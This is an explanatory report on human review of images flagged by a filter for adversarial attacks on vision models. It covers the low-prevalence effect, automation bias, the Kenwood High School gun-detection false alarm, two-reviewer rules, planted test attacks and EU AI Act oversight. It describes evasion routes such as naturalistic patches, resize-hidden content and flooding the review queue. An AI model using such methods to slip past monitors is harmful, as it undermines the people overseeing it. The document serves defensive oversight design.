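*Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) reports a test in which 130 people online judged whether single images looked "natural and realistic". They said yes for 19% of images with a plain adversarial patch, 77% of those with a faint perturbation, and 81% of those with an attack disguised in a natural style. The test included no clean images, so it doesn't show whether people noticed the faint perturbations. They might have called 23% of clean images unnatural too.

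A reviewer can see a pattern clearly without knowing why it is there, since a printed shirt can look as strange as an adversarial patch. The table summarises what a reviewer could be expected to judge.

| Type of attack | What a reviewer can see | What a reviewer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous patch | The pattern and its position | Whether someone designed it to mislead a model |
| Naturalistic or hidden patch | An ordinary object, or nothing unusual | That the region affects the model's answer |
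| Faint perturbation | The scene, and whether the model has misread it | The perturbation itself |
| Picture or text hidden by resizing | The hidden content, if the screen shows the version the model received | The hidden content, if the screen shows only the full-size image |

Asking reviewers whether the model's answer fits the image is therefore more useful than asking whether someone has manipulated the image. A person who sees a 50 sign that the model has read as 100 can correct the error without noticing any perturbation. But models also misread clean images. If the model were wrong about 5% of the flagged clean images, reviewers would find 1,500 such errors a day. They could correct these, but they would need other evidence, such as several similar uploads from one account, to distinguish attacks from ordinary errors.

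### Why reviewers miss rare attacks

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment that imitated airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later eye-tracking studies found that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rarer, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes.

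Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread the additions over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, so half the cases they saw were cancers.

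| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Test session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the test session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. The images carried marks from computer-aided detection software, but these did not prevent the misses. A test session differs from a working day in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect. The bell-curve model predicts that false positives would have fallen to about 10% if the only change had been that the radiologists became less willing to report a cancer, so other differences may have contributed.

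*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. In effect, each reviewer's own threshold for reporting an attack rises as attacks become rarer. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average shift may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

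Raising one's personal threshold makes sense when targets are rare and both kinds of error do equal harm. Reviewers of attacks on a safety system should usually accept more false alarms to avoid a miss, but seeing so few attacks in the queue leads them to do the opposite. In the example, only one flag in 3,100 is an attack, which is rarer than cancer in breast screening. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, so the miss rate for attacks this rare is uncertain.

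A lower alarm threshold can reduce the number of attacks stopped. Suppose a high threshold flags 90% of attacks and reviewers confirm 80% of those, for a combined detection rate of 72%. A lower threshold flags 96%, but the extra false alarms make attacks rarer in the queue, so reviewers confirm only 70% of the flagged attacks. The combined rate falls to 67%, and the reviewers have more images to check.

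### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. A reviewer who sees a red box around a shirt, labelled "attack, 97%", is more likely to see an attack. The bias also makes people less likely to examine images that the filter has passed.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect from automation bias. Axelsson warned that people who deal with many false alarms begin to dismiss alarms quickly or ignore them. Alert fatigue also differs from the low-prevalence effect, which can appear within a short experiment, before anyone is tired of the alarms. In a queue where almost every flag is false, alert fatigue and the low-prevalence effect would both increase misses, while automation bias would lead reviewers to confirm more false alarms.

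An operator can measure automation bias by giving two groups of reviewers the same flagged images and showing only one group the detector's score. If the group that sees the score mistakes more clean images for attacks without correctly identifying more attacks, the score is making review less accurate. To check for alert fatigue, the operator can compare reviewers' accuracy at the start and end of a shift, using images already known to be clean or attacks.

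### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

A false alarm at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, led to serious harm even though the reviewers reached the right decision. The county's schools use Omnilert, a commercial system that searches camera images for guns. The software flags an image and people decide whether it deserves a response, much as they would with a filter for adversarial inputs. Omnilert is not such a filter, though, and nobody had manipulated the image.

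On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had put an empty crisp bag in his pocket, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The company's reviewers thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district.

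Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the next 19 minutes. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety officials and a police officer who worked with them had reviewed it and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at the students, then handcuffed and searched Allen, and found only the crisp bag.

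The district's superintendent said a person has to verify a threat before police respond, CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported. In practice, the alert had already reached 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The Banner reported the findings of a state inspector general's investigation. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed that message only after also trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police.

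The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as to the bag. It is unclear whether automation bias affected the company's reviewers. The company's spokesman said that most people who knew the object wasn't a gun still thought it looked like one, while Allen said it looked like a bag of crisps. Nobody has published how reviewers would have judged the image without an alert.

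In November 2026, Allen and three other students who had been with him sued the district, the police and Omnilert. Their complaint puts the software's confidence at 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the system's alerts had required a call to the police, so the 90% figure could mislead anyone who reads it as the chance of a gun. The students also allege that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it properly before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported. The students want the district to stop using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*.

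Under the formulas for combined errors, this case would be a success, because the district's reviewers dismissed a false alarm within two minutes. But those formulas apply only if nobody acts without a confirmation, and everyone who receives an unconfirmed alert can start a response. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alarms a day in the county. If 12 people besides the reviewers received every alarm, and each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on it despite a cancellation, there would be a needless response about once a week.

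Omnilert said afterwards that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the same app, and train staff twice a year. The district told administrators to take concerns directly to its senior safety or school officials. A stricter design would send the unconfirmed image only to the reviewers, and notify others after a reviewer confirms it.

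The same product also failed to detect the gun a student used in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, so the reviewers had no alert to check. Officials blamed the failure on the positions of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*.

### What to show and who decides

The reviewer's screen should show exactly what the model received, next to the original upload at full size. Earlier video frames or a lidar reading can help with a road scene, as can the address a button links to on a suspicious sign-in page. The screen should also give a specific reason for the flag, such as "the label changes when this area is covered". Reviewers learn little from a bare percentage and can easily mistake it for the probability of an attack.

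Reviewers can limit automation bias by recording what the image shows before the screen displays the model's answer and the marked region. If this takes an extra 10 seconds per image, it adds 83 hours of work a day for 30,000 flags and about 3 hours for 1,000. A filter with fewer false alarms therefore leaves time for more careful review.

A second reviewer can reduce either kind of error, depending on the rule for combining the two decisions. The table uses the same reviewers as before and assumes that their errors are independent.

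| Rule | Attacks confirmed, of 9.6 flagged | Clean images confirmed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 8.6 | 600 | 250 hours |
| A second reviewer must agree with each confirmation | 7.8 | 12 | 255 hours |
| Two reviewers check everything, and either can confirm | 9.5 | 1,190 | 500 hours |

Requiring two reviewers to agree takes only five more hours, because the second checks only the images the first has confirmed. It suits drastic responses such as calling the police, while letting either reviewer confirm an image suits minor ones such as asking for another picture. In both cases, the second reviewer should decide without knowing the first's reasons.

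In practice, reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, since if one person can't see a patch, another will probably miss it too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that experiments have given conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect.

A time limit on review needs a rule for images still unreviewed when it expires. If they pass automatically, an attacker can flood the queue and wait. If the system rejects them, legitimate users suffer when there are too few reviewers. A safe fallback, such as requesting another picture or checking identity manually, is usually better. Giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee fewer misses. Making people wait before answering has not eliminated the low-prevalence effect, and neither has showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked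 at.

The operator should also name the people who may overrule a reviewer. Anyone may have a good reason to question a decision, and at Kenwood the principal had seen what looked like a threat. But a request to reopen a case should go to the person who closed it or to a named supervisor, whose screen shows the earlier decision and the reason for it. In an emergency, staff must still be able to call the police about something they have seen themselves, but they should mention if a reviewer has already cancelled an alert about the same person.

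### Planting known attacks in the queue

Airports use planted test images to monitor their baggage screeners. Threat Image Projection inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and screeners learn immediately if they have found it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also reduce misses. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-shaped distractors, and 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. About half the students saw 50 extra images, all containing a T, scattered through one block of 250 ordinary ones. After the student answered each extra image, a red circle marked the T. The other students saw 50 extra images in one group halfway through, half of them with a T. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary images,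 and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, which used bursts of common targets, did produce more false alarms.

When students had to find either a T or an O, planting mostly one letter helped them mainly with that letter. Eye tracking suggested that the planted cases drew people's attention to similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the image. An operator who plants only bright square patches could therefore train reviewers to look for those while they continue to miss naturalistic ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its full title that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, which uses a second reader.

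Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that an image was clean, which may strengthen the expectation that the next one will be too. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted cases help by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. An operator might therefore tell reviewers when they miss a planted attack, but not each time they correctly dismiss a clean image.

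The more false alarms there are, the more planted attacks are needed. With 30,000 false alarms a day, raising the share of attacks in the queue to 10% would take about 3,300 planted attacks and 28 hours of review. With 1,000 false alarms a day, it would take about 100 planted attacks and less than an hour.

Planted cases also measure the share of flagged attacks that reviewers confirm. If reviewers confirm 180 of 200, the estimate is 90%, with a plausible range of about 85% to 93%. The system must block any real response to these cases. Evans and colleagues used fictitious patient details and revealed that a case was planted only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. A school could not safely plant gun alerts if they went to 15 people before anyone reviewed them.

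### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The duties apply to the high-risk system as a whole, so they are relevant to a filter when people reviewing its flagged images are part of that oversight. The Article does not set an acceptable rate of false alarms or misses.

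The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover an entry gate that only checks whether visitors are who they claim to be. Requiring both people to agree protects the public against false matches but can also increase misses.

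An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Auditing the images that pass

Reviewing flagged images does not show how many attacks the filter missed. To estimate that number, an operator could inspect a random sample of the roughly 970,000 images that pass each day. Checking 10,000 takes another 83 hours. If reviewers find no attacks, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, or about 290 misses among all the images that passed. This limit holds only if reviewers recognise every attack in the sample. If they recognise only half, the upper limit doubles to about 580 misses.

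With 10 attacks a day, such an audit can hardly distinguish a good filter from a useless one. Even if the filter missed all 10, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Random checks can still reveal other problems, such as a camera that has moved or a common error by the vision model. Searching for images that resemble confirmed attacks is a better way to find missed ones, since campaigns often reuse a picture, as Yuan and colleagues found with altered advertisements.

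To estimate the miss rate, the operator needs known attacks. The operator can mix 300 of them with ordinary traffic at the start of the system, then count how many the filter flags and how many of those the reviewers confirm. If the filter misses 12, its estimated miss rate is 4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 7%. If the reviewers then dismiss 29 of the 288 flagged attacks, the combined miss rate is 41 of 300, or about 14%.

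Airport security tests work in a similar way. Fortune (2017) reported that undercover investigators carried mock knives, guns and explosives through US checkpoints that year, and that a source put the failure rate at around 80%. The failures came from screeners, equipment and procedures, so testing the screeners alone would not have found them all. Operators should include adaptive attacks and naturalistic patches among the attacks they plant, and replace them regularly so that neither the detector nor the reviewers learn to recognise them.
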